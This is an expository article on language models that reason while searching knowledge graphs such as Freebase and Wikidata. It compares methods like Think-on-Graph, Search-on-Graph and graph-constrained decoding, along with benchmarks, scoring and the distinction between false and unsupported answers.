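# Search-augmented reasoning models on graph-structured knowledge and their reliability against hallucination

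## What graphs, search and reasoning models are

A search-augmented reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers a question, and that can pause to run a search, read the results and continue. The best-known systems search web pages or an encyclopedia. Researchers have also used such models with graphs, which are collections of facts or records joined by labelled links. Part of the appeal is that a graph of facts stores each fact as a separate item that a person can look up. That ought to reduce hallucination, in which a language model presents false statements as fact. Whether it does depends on how the model queries the graph, what the graph contains and how researchers score the answers. Most published tests use models of 3 to 72 billion parameters or systems of GPT-4's class, all well behind the best public models of late 2026, so every figure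 applies to a particular model at a particular date.

### Triples, hops and three kinds of graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples. Each triple joins two entities (people, places, things) by a relation, as in (Olympia, capital of, Washington). The order matters, since swapping Olympia and Washington would make the statement false. Formally, the graph is a set of triples (*e*, *r*, *e′*), where *e* and *e′* are entities and *r* is a relation.

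The same entity appears in many triples, which links them into a network that a program can walk through. Each step along a link is called a hop. Answering "What is the capital of Washington state?" takes one hop, and answering a multi-hop question takes several. The walk starts from a topic entity, an entity named in the question.

Most of the standard tests draw on Freebase or Wikidata. Metaweb launched Freebase in 2007 and filled it from Wikipedia, other public sources and volunteers' contributions. Google bought Metaweb in 2010, and by January 2014 Freebase held about 44 million topics and 2.4 billion facts. Google took the site offline in May 2016, though researchers still run copies on their own servers. Tests built on Freebase therefore reflect the world as it was a decade ago. The Wikimedia Foundation launched Wikidata in 2012, and it is still growing, with about 1.65 billion statements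 in early 2025. Researchers usually query both in SPARQL, a language in which a query is a pattern of triples with blanks for the database to fill.

Freebase and Wikidata are curated knowledge graphs, maintained by people who agree on what the relations mean. In a text-attributed graph, by contrast, the nodes contain text, such as the title and abstract of a scientific paper, and the links may record only that one paper cites another. Most of the information is in the nodes, so a search has to consider a paper's text as well as its neighbours.

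Other graphs are built directly from documents. Older software used separate programs to spot entities, classify relations and match up names. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can now do all of these jobs from a prompt and return the triples directly. GraphRAG, a prominent 2024 example from Microsoft Research, builds a graph from a collection of documents and then summarises clusters of related entities. It is slow to set up. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of what graphs can do for language models, cites 281 minutes to process one million tokens (words and word fragments) with GPT-4.

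A curated graph may lack a fact or hold an outdated one. An extracted graph may contain triples with no basis in any document, because the model that wrote them can hallucinate too. Checking an answer against an extracted graph is therefore a weaker test than checking it against Wikidata.

### From one search to a loop of searches

The simplest way to connect a language model to outside knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which dates from 2020. A program finds passages that resemble the user's question and puts them in the prompt, and the model then answers. This method also works with a graph: the program fetches a static subgraph, a piece of the graph around the topic entities, and writes it into the prompt as text.

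The weakness is that the search happens only once, before the model has worked out what information it needs. For example, if a question asks for the capital of a state that it describes but doesn't name, the state has to be identified before its capital can be looked up.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ write long chains of steps before answering, which they learned to do largely through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This helps with mathematics and science problems, but each step builds on the ones before it. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chemistry question that asks for the number of carbon atoms left after three reactions. A model that does not know the structure of the starting compound has to guess, and every later step depends on that guess. They also counted hedging words in the output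 of QwQ-32B-Preview on hard science questions, where "perhaps" appeared more than 30 times per answer on average.

Search-o1, from January 2025, deals with this by letting the model search the web in the middle of its reasoning. The method uses instructions in the prompt and requires no further training. When its reasoning reaches an uncertain point, the model writes a search query between two special markers. A program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to a web search engine, which returns ten documents. In a separate run, the same model reads those documents alongside the reasoning so far and condenses them to the relevant information. The program inserts this short text into the chain, and the reasoning resumes. The cycle can repeat many times.

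With QwQ-32B-Preview, accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions was 58.1% without search and 58.6% with one-shot RAG. It rose to 61.6% when the model chose its own searches, and to 63.6% with the condensing step added. The last gain is only four questions, so it is weak evidence that condensing helps. Multi-hop questions provide stronger evidence for the full system. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the share of exactly right answers rose from 34.2% with one-shot RAG to 45.2% with the full system. On two sets of single-hop questions, letting the model choose its own searches made almost no difference (47.8% against 47.6%). Repeated searching seems to help mainly when one result determines what to look for next.

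Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a model to run the loop instead of only describing it in a prompt. Their template asks the model to reason every time it receives new information, to write a query between search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between answer tags. The software around the model works as follows:

1. The model generates text until it closes a search tag or an answer tag.
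2. If it has written a query, the software runs the search and appends the results between information tags.
3. If it has written an answer, the attempt ends.
4. If it has written neither, the software inserts a line telling it that its action was not correct and that it should rethink.
5. The loop goes on until an answer appears or the model has used up a fixed number of actions.

A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, including its reasoning, searches, results and answer. In training, a trajectory earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the training calculation so that the model learned only from text it had generated. When they included the passages, the larger model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

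Search-R1 trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Across seven sets of questions, the 7B model averaged 43.1% exactly right answers, against 30.4% for one-shot RAG; the best 3B version averaged 33.6%, against 27.0%. This comparison somewhat favors Search-R1, because the RAG models had no extra training. A fairer comparison is with the same 7B model after similar reinforcement learning but without a search engine, which averaged 27.6%. Searching therefore accounts for much of the gain. The reward depends only on the last line of the trajectory, so a model that searches badly but guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that finds the evidence.

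### One question, worked through

Moving the loop from text to a graph mostly means changing the search tool. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, a tool that accepts a list of entities and a direction and returns a table of the triples that touch those entities. The model can also restrict the table to certain relations. Their worked example comes from a standard benchmark and asks, in slightly awkward English, for the state capital where the major export is apple trees. The path to the answer has three hops:

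1. From the topic entity, Apple Tree, a link leads to a record that has no name of its own. Freebase uses such records for facts with more than two parts, such as an actor's performance in a particular film. This one ties the product to a place that exports it.
2. From the record, a link leads to Washington.
3. From Washington, a link leads to its capital, Olympia.

At each node it visits, the model also has to ignore unhelpful links in the table. As is usual on these benchmarks, the researchers tell the model which node is the topic entity, where the search starts. They presume that it would do worse if it had to find that node itself.

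The process can break down in at least four places, and the remedies are different.

The model may run the wrong search. It might follow the link from Apple Tree to its botanical family, or search incoming links when the fact it needs is on an outgoing one. Sun and colleagues also found that with an earlier version of the tool, which took one entity at a time, the model often opened only some of the unnamed records it had found and missed any answers linked to the rest. The newer tool therefore takes all the records in one call.

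The graph may also lack the fact a question needs. If Freebase had no link from Washington to Olympia, for example, a model could search flawlessly and still find nothing. The honest response would be to abstain, or decline to answer for lack of evidence. Training that rewards only correct answers gives the model little incentive to do so, since a guess has some chance of being right.

Sometimes the search returns the right triples, but the model misreads them. It might stop one hop early and answer "Washington", or pick Seattle from a long table of places in the state. More searching would not help, because the model already has the evidence.

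Finally, the model may write "Olympia" without having fetched anything that shows it, because state capitals appear often in the text that language models learn from. Without any access to a graph, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions in WebQSP, a popular benchmark, and at best 42.0% and 28.8% in two harder ones. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a model searched well. Having a search tool does not guarantee that a model benefits from it, either. With the tool but no training in its use, the same model scored only about 50% on WebQSP, less than it had from memory, although it nearly doubled its score on the hardest of the three benchmarks.

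### False answers and unsupported ones

The wrong search and the missing fact both lead to retrieval errors, in which a search misses a fact that the answer needs or returns a misleading one. A retrieval error becomes a hallucination only if the model then gives a false answer, such as naming Spokane as the capital. The misread table can lead to the same false answer without a retrieval error.

If the model answers "Olympia" from memory, the answer is true but unsupported, because it does not follow from the triples that the model retrieved. Common definitions do not clearly separate this case from hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), applies the word to content that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support, which would make the correct answer a hallucination. The survey does distinguish output that contradicts its source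 from output that adds something the source does not contain, and it notes that such additions are often true. One of its examples is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds the year in which she finished the manuscript. The narrower usage, in which a hallucination has to be false, separates the question of whether an answer is true from the question of whether the model found grounds for it.

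The second question matters even when the answer to the first is yes. If a model recalls "Olympia" from memory, a user can't check it against the trajectory, and the next answer from memory may be wrong but look the same. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal test of support around this distinction and describes systems that fetch the first hop of the evidence and then answer. Evidence coverage is the share of the necessary triples that a model retrieves. A model that found the export record and Washington, but filled in the capital from memory, would have a coverage of two thirds.

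An answer can be fully supported by the graph and still be false. If the graph lists a mayor who has left office, a model asked for the current mayor can retrieve that triple, read it correctly and name the wrong person.

### How the tests keep score

Three scores recur in this field, and all of them compare the final answer with a reference answer. Exact match gives a point only if the two are identical, usually after tidying up capitals and punctuation. Hits@1 looks at the first answer that the system gives and asks whether it is correct. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the given answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right answers that the system gave:

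F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a question has four correct answers and a model lists three answers, two of them right, including the first, then precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.57. The model gets full marks on Hits@1 and none on exact match. When the answer is a phrase rather than a list, F1 usually measures word overlap, which is why Li and colleagues could report an exact match of 45.2% and an F1 of 57.3% for the same system on HotpotQA.

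Sun and colleagues treat exact match and Hits@1 as one measure in their work on Search-on-Graph-R1. Hits@1 can be too strict when a question has many valid answers but the annotators recorded only one. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) gives the example of a request to name any film by a given director. None of the three scores measures the trajectory, so a model that answers "Olympia" from memory scores the same as one that reaches it in three hops through the graph.

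Three benchmarks, all built on Freebase, come up again and again:

- **WebQSP** has 4,737 questions that began as real suggestions from Google's search box, to which researchers later added SPARQL queries. According to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020), 84% of the questions in its parent collection were simple ones.
- **Complex WebQuestions (CWQ)**, which Talmor and Berant (2018) released with *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, has 34,689 questions and is the source of the apple-tree example. Its makers took queries from WebQSP, added conditions by rule and paid crowd workers to rephrase the results in natural English, as *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* (2018) recounts. Some questions need up to four hops, by the count in *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024).
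- **GrailQA**, which *Beyond I.I.D* (2020) introduced, has 64,331 questions and tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar material: questions like those in training, new combinations of familiar relations, and relations that never appeared in training at all.

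## Querying a knowledge graph hop by hop

The apple-tree question depends on three linked triples, which a system can retrieve from the graph in three ways. It can translate the whole question into one formal query for the database to run. It can fetch part of the graph in advance for a language model to read. Or it can let the model explore the graph, looking at what surrounds one entity before deciding where to go next. Search-augmented reasoning models use this third method. The other two usually need fewer calls to a language model, and they fail in different ways.

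### One query, one subgraph or many small searches

Written as a formal query, with simplified relation names, the question looks roughly like this:

- Apple Tree → exported in → ?record
- ?record → exporting place → ?place
- ?place → capital → ?answer

The database fills in all the blanks at once and returns every match. SPARQL can also count, sort and filter, so it suits questions such as "which state has the most…". But the model must know the names of the relations, and that an intermediate record connects the entities, before it has seen any of the graph. One wrong relation can make the query return nothing, and an empty result doesn't show which line was wrong or whether the fact is missing from the graph. *GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2024) notes that models also sometimes write queries that do not run. If a query follows the wrong relation but still returns an answer, the error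 is harder to catch because the result looks like any other.

The second method fetches a static subgraph. *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) introduced one such system, SubgraphRAG. It estimates the probability that each triple near the topic entities is relevant, then puts the 100 highest-scoring triples in the prompt. A small neural network scores each triple using the wording of the question, the entities and the relation, along with the entities' positions in the graph. To encode position, the software marks each topic entity with 1 and every other entity with 0, then repeatedly replaces each entity's value with the average value of the entities that point to it. After two rounds, only entities at the end of a two-hop path from a topic entity have a value above zero. A second set of rounds follows the links in reverse.

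SubgraphRAG scores each triple τ separately, so the probability of a whole subgraph *S* is a product:

P(*S*) = ∏ *p*(τ) for triples in *S* × ∏ (1 − *p*(τ)) for triples left out

This makes the search fast, since the software can score all the triples in parallel. It also means that nothing forces the chosen triples to form a complete path. On CWQ, the top 100 triples included 83% of the triples on the shortest paths between topic and answer entities for one-hop questions and 82% for two-hop questions, but only 63% for questions of three or more hops. (The shortest paths are a stand-in for the true evidence, which nobody has labelled.)

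If the subgraph leaves out a necessary triple, the model cannot go back for it. Irrelevant triples can also make its answers worse. In one test on WebQSP, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one right answer to 51.9% of questions with no triples in the prompt. With randomly chosen triples, none containing the answer, the figure fell to 33.5%. With SubgraphRAG's own selection, it was 86.6%. A larger subgraph leaves out fewer necessary triples but includes more irrelevant ones, and models differ in how many they can handle. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did worse with more triples, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score on CWQ rose from 62.0% with 100 triples to 65.0% with 500.

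GNN-RAG also fetches its facts in advance, but it finds likely answers before it looks for evidence. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its representation of each entity with information from the neighbours, giving more weight to relations that fit the question. It then picks likely answers, and the software extracts the shortest paths from the topic entities to those candidates. On two-hop WebQSP questions, the retrieved material contained a correct answer 88.5% of the time, against 82.1% for a rival method in which a fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-7B proposes paths of relations. On one-hop questions the rival method did better, with 87.1% against 82.4%. The network follows graph structure well but is poor at interpreting wording. In one example, it failed to connect "make the laws" with a relation called "jurisdiction.bodies". Using both retrievers together raised the share of WebQSP questions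 with at least one right answer from 85.7% to 90.7%.

When GNN-RAG picks a wrong candidate answer, it still supplies a real path to that candidate, so the model receives true triples that lead to a wrong answer.

Exploration avoids some of these problems because the model sees which relations exist before it chooses one. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the majority party in Australia, where the graph has no "majority party" relation. A formal query fails, but an exploring model can find the triple naming Anthony Albanese as prime minister and supply his party from memory. The model can then answer correctly, although the graph does not support the last step.

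Querying hop by hop makes the process longer and requires more decisions. Ying, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphScout* that a model with only one-hop tools has to make call after call even when it has already identified the path to follow. Their system therefore lets the model write short programs that query the graph, so it can combine exploration with formal queries.

### Linking names to entities

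Exploring a knowledge graph requires a starting entity. Entity linking finds one by matching the names in a question to entities in the graph. This is hard because names can be ambiguous. "Washington" could be a state, a city or a president, and "Apple" could be a company or a fruit. A model also can't be expected to guess an entity's identifier, such as m.07_m2, which Freebase uses for Vincent van Gogh.

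GraphScout's search tool compares a name with the text attached to each node and returns the closest candidates. In *Cognition on Graph* (2026), the model splits the question into smaller queries and names a starting entity for each. With either method, an early mistake is hard to spot later. If the search starts from the wrong Washington, for example, every triple it returns may be true but about the wrong place.

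Most benchmark runs skip entity linking. *Search-on-Graph* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the correct topic entities that come with each dataset, and cites two other systems, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, as precedents. GNN-RAG also starts from entities that are already linked. The published scores therefore leave out any linking errors. If a linker found the right entity for 90% of questions, and a system answered 91% of those correctly but never recovered from a bad link, its overall accuracy would be about 82%.

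### Choosing which links to follow

Think-on-Graph, from 2023, set the pattern that many later systems react against. It uses beam search, which means keeping a fixed number of the best partial paths and dropping the rest. By default it keeps three paths and goes at most three hops deep. Each round works as follows:

1. The software lists all the relations attached to the current entities, in both directions.
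2. The model scores the relations against the question and keeps the best three.
3. The software fetches the entities at the other end of those relations.
4. The model scores the entities and keeps the best three paths.
5. The model judges whether the paths contain enough to answer. If not, another round begins.

With *N* paths and a depth of *D*, this takes up to 2*ND* + *D* + 1 calls to the model, or 22 at the default settings. Scoring with a text-similarity program instead of ChatGPT reduces the number of calls, but it lowered accuracy on a sample of WebQSP from 76.2% to 66.3% with one program and to 58.7% with another.

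Search-on-Graph, which first appeared in October 2025, is the untrained predecessor of Search-on-Graph-R1. It gives the model five worked examples and an earlier version of the same search tool, which takes one entity at a time. It has no separate scoring step and no fixed number of paths. The model reads each table of results with the question and all its earlier searches in its context, and usually picks one relation, then reads all the entities that relation leads to.

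The difference matters most when a necessary relation has little to do with the wording of the question. To find the capital of van Gogh's birth country, the model goes from van Gogh to Zundert, the town where he was born, then along "contained by" to the Netherlands, and then to Amsterdam. Nothing in the question resembles "contained by", so a scorer given only the question and a list of relations might well drop it. A model that has already reached Zundert has good reason to choose it, because Zundert is a town and the next step requires a country.

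The table gives the share of questions each system answered correctly, according to the Search-on-Graph paper. The GrailQA figures for Think-on-Graph and Search-on-Graph come from a sample of 1,000 questions.

| System and model | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a graph | 68.4% | 51.7% | 35.3% |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 (original result) | 82.6% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o (rerun) | 80.2% | 48.9% | 65.5% |
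| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4 | 87.3% | 75.0% | 84.7% |
| Search-on-Graph, GPT-4o | 91.3% | 75.1% | 86.9% |

Search-on-Graph beats a rerun of Think-on-Graph with the same model by 11 to 26 points, but the rerun's scores were surprisingly low. On CWQ, it did worse than GPT-4o with no graph. The Search-on-Graph team attributes the drop from the original result to GPT-4 being better than GPT-4o at complex reasoning. This explanation is not very convincing, because when the models reasoned step by step without a graph, GPT-4 scored 46.0% on CWQ in the Think-on-Graph tests and GPT-4o scored 52.4% in the later ones. The SubgraphRAG team also failed to reproduce Think-on-Graph's scores with the published code. The size of Search-on-Graph's advantage is therefore uncertain.

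On CWQ, it made 5.2 model calls per question, against 11.4 for Think-on-Graph, but it processed almost five times as much input text because each call includes the whole history. It was about twice as fast as Think-on-Graph on WebQSP and somewhat slower on CWQ.

### Hubs and records without names

Some entities have thousands of neighbours. A country, for example, is linked to its cities, its citizens and the companies based there. Putting all of them in the prompt would make the one useful triple hard to find, and they might not all fit.

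When an entity has more than 50 neighbours, Search-on-Graph returns only the types of relation. The model chooses among them and searches again. On about 200 single-hop questions with Qwen3-30B, this extra step cut the amount of text per question by around 30% and raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.0%, a gain of about seven questions. A filtered list can still be too long, so the tool cuts it off after 1,000 triples. If the answer is in the part cut off, the model may not find out.

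Questions that ask for the largest, oldest or highest of something are especially prone to error, because the model needs the complete list of candidates to compare them. Search-on-Graph scored 56.9% on these questions in CWQ, against 75.1% overall. A SPARQL query can make the same comparison with a single instruction to sort the results.

An actor in Freebase may have dozens of unnamed records. Because a model has no names to judge them by, a system that keeps only the best three has almost no basis for choosing. One variant of Think-on-Graph avoids this choice by picking entities at random and relying on the relations instead.

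Reaching a fact through a record also takes two hops instead of one. The apple-tree question therefore takes three hops, Think-on-Graph's limit, though it sounds like a two-step problem. Wikidata instead attaches such details to a statement as qualifiers. Search-on-Graph worked on both graphs without changes to its method.

### Going back, and knowing when to stop

Beam search offers some protection against a wrong turn, since two other paths remain, but Think-on-Graph does not return to a path once it has dropped it. Plan-on-Graph, which Chen and colleagues released in 2024, can backtrack. As *ReMindRAG* (2025) summarises it, the model first splits the question into smaller objectives, then records the triples it has found, the paths it has taken and the status of each objective. When the evidence falls short, it uses this record to decide whether to return to an entity it visited earlier.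 The record also helps it keep track of conditions in the question that it might otherwise lose.

Plan-on-Graph outscored Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 on all three benchmarks in the table, but the benefit may depend on the setting. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adapted the method to a graph extracted from documents, with questions that arrived in pieces over several turns. The additional calls to the model did not produce competitive answers there. The planner had only the latest piece of a question to work from, which was too little to break down.

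Search-on-Graph keeps all earlier tables in the model's context, so the model can search from any entity that has already appeared, without a special backtracking mechanism.

Systems also differ in what they do when the search doesn't find enough evidence. If Think-on-Graph reaches its depth limit without enough, it prompts the model to answer from memory alone. Sun and colleagues analysed its correct answers on three benchmarks and found that roughly 20% relied entirely on the model's own knowledge and about 7% combined that knowledge with triples from the graph, so more than a quarter were at least partly unsupported by the graph. Search-on-Graph sets no fixed depth and lets the model decide when to stop. This removes one cause of premature guessing, but it relies on the model to recognise when it has enough evidence.

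### GraphWalk: walking the graph or reading all of it

On the Freebase benchmarks, a model may have learned the answer in training and not need to search. To rule this out, *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) uses randomly generated graphs in which every label is a meaningless string of four to eight characters.

They wrote 12 types of question and tested each on ten graphs, for 120 questions per model. Some models received four simple tools: one to find a node by a property, one to list its neighbours, one to list the values a property can take, and one to write down a thought. Others received no tools and had the entire graph in the prompt. The researchers liken the full graph to a perfectly retrieved subgraph because it contains every necessary fact, but it also includes all the unnecessary facts that a good retriever would remove.

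Five models without special training in reasoning answered the questions with and without tools. All five got more questions completely right with tools. GPT-4.1, the best of them, went from 21 to 35 out of 120, and the number of wrong items in its answers fell from 1,006 to 232.

Tools did not improve every measure. Ghandi and colleagues describe improvements in precision, recall and F1, but in their own results F1 was lower with tools for all five models, falling from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4.1. Walking the graph seems to have produced results closer to all or nothing. A model that finds the right path gets the full answer, but one that takes a wrong turn may return nothing useful. A model that reads the whole graph often gets part of the answer.

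Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, took the test only without tools. On graphs of up to 100 nodes, o4-mini got 59 questions right, far more than GPT-4.1 with tools, while o3-mini got 27. The picture changed as the graphs grew:

| Nodes in the graph | GPT-4.1 with tools | GPT-4.1 without tools | o4-mini without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.2% | 17.5% | 49.2% |
| 150 | 28.3% | 29.2% | 37.5% |
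| 200 | 28.3% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 500 | 26.7% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

At 500 nodes the graph still fitted in o4-mini's context window, yet the model got only five questions right. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 with tools hardly declined, because it retrieves only one neighbourhood at each step, however large the graph is. The larger graphs also had more node types, relation types and properties, so the test did not isolate the effect of size. But Freebase is far larger than 500 nodes, so the advantage of querying hop by hop should matter far more in practice than in this test.

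The experiment did not include a reasoning model with traversal tools, the combination most relevant to search-augmented reasoning. Sun and colleagues partly filled this gap with their Search-on-Graph tests. They gave the same search tool to two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version did better in every setting, and its lead was largest on multi-hop questions.

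The tools did not help the models count. The five models with tools found nodes by a given property 47 times out of 50, but when asked to count nodes or links, they got none right in 100 attempts. None of the tools can count, so a model has to collect every item and keep a tally, whereas a formal query could count them in one line.

### How errors build up

If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, and the hops are independent, its chance of getting all *n* hops right is *pⁿ*. At 90% per hop, that gives 81% for two hops, 73% for three and about 66% for four. To reach 90% over four hops, the model would need to get each one right about 97.4% of the time.

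This is a useful first estimate, but hops aren't independent, partly because a model can backtrack. If it detects half of its wrong hops and retries each of those once, again with a 90% chance of success, its success rate per hop becomes 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 94.5%. Its chance of getting all four hops right then rises from 66% to about 80%.

The graph may also contain more than one route to the answer. If two independent routes each have a 66% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one works, although the model still has to identify which. Think-on-Graph's tests with ChatGPT suggest that keeping several paths helps considerably. The system answered 58.8% of a sample of CWQ questions when it kept three paths at each step, compared with 30.1% when it kept only the best one.

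Sun and colleagues also found that in about 21% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers, the path shared no relations with the reference query. They take this as evidence that the system found new routes. In some of these cases, the model may instead have answered from memory, since it relied on memory alone for a similar share of correct answers.

Questions also vary in difficulty. If a model is always right on half of them and right 80% of the time per hop on the rest, its average accuracy per hop is still 90%, but it gets all four hops right on about 70% of four-hop questions. Errors concentrated in certain questions lower overall accuracy less than errors spread evenly. Dependence between hops can also reduce accuracy. If a model misreads the question at the start, it is likely to choose badly at every hop, and going back will not help.

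A small experiment in GraphWalk shows that the simple formula can be far off. The researchers gave models ten mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, each with a route of at least 15 steps, and a tool that showed the open squares next to the current one. A model that got each step right 90% of the time and could not correct its mistakes would finish about one maze in five. GPT-4.1 solved all ten. Labels giving each square's straight-line distance to the goal helped, as did the walls, which soon block a wrong turn. In a knowledge graph, a wrong relation usually leads to another real entity with plausible relations of its own, so the model may have no sign that it should turn back.

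## Restricting answers to paths that exist in the graph

A model exploring a graph can follow only links that exist, but it can write anything about what it found. After retrieving the right tables for the apple-tree question, it might still state in its reasoning that the capital of Washington is Seattle, and a reader would have to look up the triple to notice the error. Some methods prevent this with software that, while the model writes out a path, blocks every word that would lead to a link the graph doesn't contain.

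### Planning a path, then looking it up

An earlier method, *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), partly restricts answers to paths in the graph. It trains LLaMA2-Chat-7B to plan a relation path, a sequence of relations without the entities between them, before any search takes place. For the apple-tree question, a good plan would be "exported in, exporting place, capital". A program starts at the topic entity, follows those relations and returns every matching path. The same model then reads the paths and answers. Relations change less often than entities do, so the model can memorise Freebase's relations in training and still look up its facts in the graph.

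The method, RoG, scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ (Hits@1). Without the planning step, its F1 on WebQSP fell from 70.8% to 49.7%. The plans also retrieve a lot of irrelevant material. When the researchers skipped the final reading step on CWQ and took every answer on the retrieved paths, precision was only 18.9%.

The program returns only paths that exist in the graph, but the model writes the plan as free text. It can name a relation that Freebase lacks, or put real relations in an order that matches no path, and then the lookup returns nothing.

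### Choosing each word from a tree

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, introduced GCR, a method that checks a path against the graph while the model is writing it. Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. GCR removes the tokens that don't fit the graph before the software picks.

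To know which tokens fit, a program first collects all paths of up to two hops from the topic entity. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores the result in a prefix tree, or trie, in which paths that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge. Here is a tiny tree for the apple-tree question, with simplified names and an extra hop so that it reaches the answer:

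```
Apple Tree
├─ family ─ Rosaceae
└─ exported in ─ record ─ exporting place ─ Washington

├─ capital ─ Olympia

└─ largest city ─ Seattle
```

Suppose that each name is a single token. The path must begin with "Apple Tree", followed by either "family" or "exported in". If the model picks "exported in", the tree allows only one sequence of tokens up to and including "Washington". The model might then give "governor" a probability of 50%, "capital" 30%, "largest city" 10% and other tokens the remaining 10%. The tree has branches only for "capital" and "largest city", so the software sets the probability of every other token, including "governor", to zero. It then rescales the two that remain to add up to 100%, which gives 75% and 25%. If the model picks "capital", the next token must be "Olympia", even if the model gave "Seattle" a higher probability.

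As a formula, the new probability of a token *w* is

P′(*w*) = P(*w*) *C*(*w*) / Σ P(*v*) *C*(*v*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. *C*(*w*) is 1 if the text so far, followed by *w*, matches the beginning of a stored path, and 0 otherwise.

Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a proposed answer. GCR uses beam search to produce ten paths, each with a proposed answer, and passes them all to a second, general-purpose model, which writes the final answer.

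With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B generating the paths and ChatGPT generating the answers, GCR got at least one right answer on 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4o-mini gave 92.2% and 75.8%. Removing either model's step lowered F1 on CWQ. It fell from 60.9% to 37.5% when ChatGPT received every two-hop path instead of the ten that Llama had generated, and to 39.4% when the researchers used Llama's proposed answers directly.

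Luo and colleagues also measured the share of correctly answered questions whose written path exists in the graph. With the tree, this share was 100% on both benchmarks, which the method guarantees. Without the tree, it fell to 48.1% on CWQ, while the share of questions answered correctly barely changed. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama. On CWQ, the constraint therefore made the written reasoning checkable without noticeably improving the answers, whereas on WebQSP it improved both.

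### Growing the tree one triple at a time

GCR fixes its tree before the model starts writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding on Graphs*, instead have the model build what they call a well-formed chain, a sequence of triples that meets two conditions:

1. Every triple in the chain is in the graph.
2. Every triple includes at least one entity that the question names or that an earlier triple in the chain contains.

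The second condition lets a chain go back to an earlier entity and branch off, or use a triple in reverse. One example in the paper is a question about the national flower of the place where the film *Blue Hawaii* is set. The first triple links the film to Hawaii. The chain then uses the triple (Hawaiian hibiscus, official symbol of, Hawaii) in reverse, because the known entity, Hawaii, comes last.

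DoG first restricts the model to a tree of all the triples that touch the topic entity. After the model completes a triple, the software lifts the restriction so the model can comment on what it has found. If the model then writes a marker that opens a new triple, the software restores the restriction with a larger tree that includes the neighbours of the entities just visited. This resembles the loop in a search-augmented reasoning model, except that in DoG the model already has the graph in its prompt and the software controls what it can write. DoG needs three worked examples but no training.

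Li and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without the constraint. The table shows the results on 2WikiMultihop, a benchmark where every question needs at least two hops. The last three columns cover only questions that need more than two. A triple is invalid if it breaks either condition. Triple F1 measures the overlap between the model's triples and the reference chain.

| Model | Accuracy without → with constraint | Invalid triples without constraint | Triple F1 without constraint | Triple F1 with constraint |
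|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9% → 84.0% | 16.7% | 66.8% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0% → 82.3% | 11.3% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% → 83.0% | 19.8% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

With the constraint, none of the three models produced invalid triples. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points here and by similar amounts on CWQ. Keeping three chains at each step instead of one usually raised accuracy a little more. With three chains, the models scored 74.1% to 76.2% on CWQ and 91.4% to 92.7% on WebQSP.

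These scores are not directly comparable with GCR's because the DoG tests left out questions whose graph did not contain the answer, which reduced the CWQ test set from 3,531 questions to 2,617.

### A real path can answer the wrong question

Both methods guarantee that every link in a completed path or chain exists in the graph, but not that the path is relevant to the question. In the small tree above, the model could have chosen "largest city" after "Washington" and written a path ending in Seattle. Every link in that path is real, but the path answers a different question.

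GCR made this kind of mistake when asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. It generated a real path from her to a record of a government post, and then to the place that post covered. It answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the district of South Brisbane.

A path that follows the right relations can still end at a wrong answer. One of RoG's examples is a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The graph links that team, the St. Louis Cardinals, to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium through the same "arena" relation. Both paths are valid, and neither shows that only Busch Stadium is the team's home, so the model has to work that out itself.

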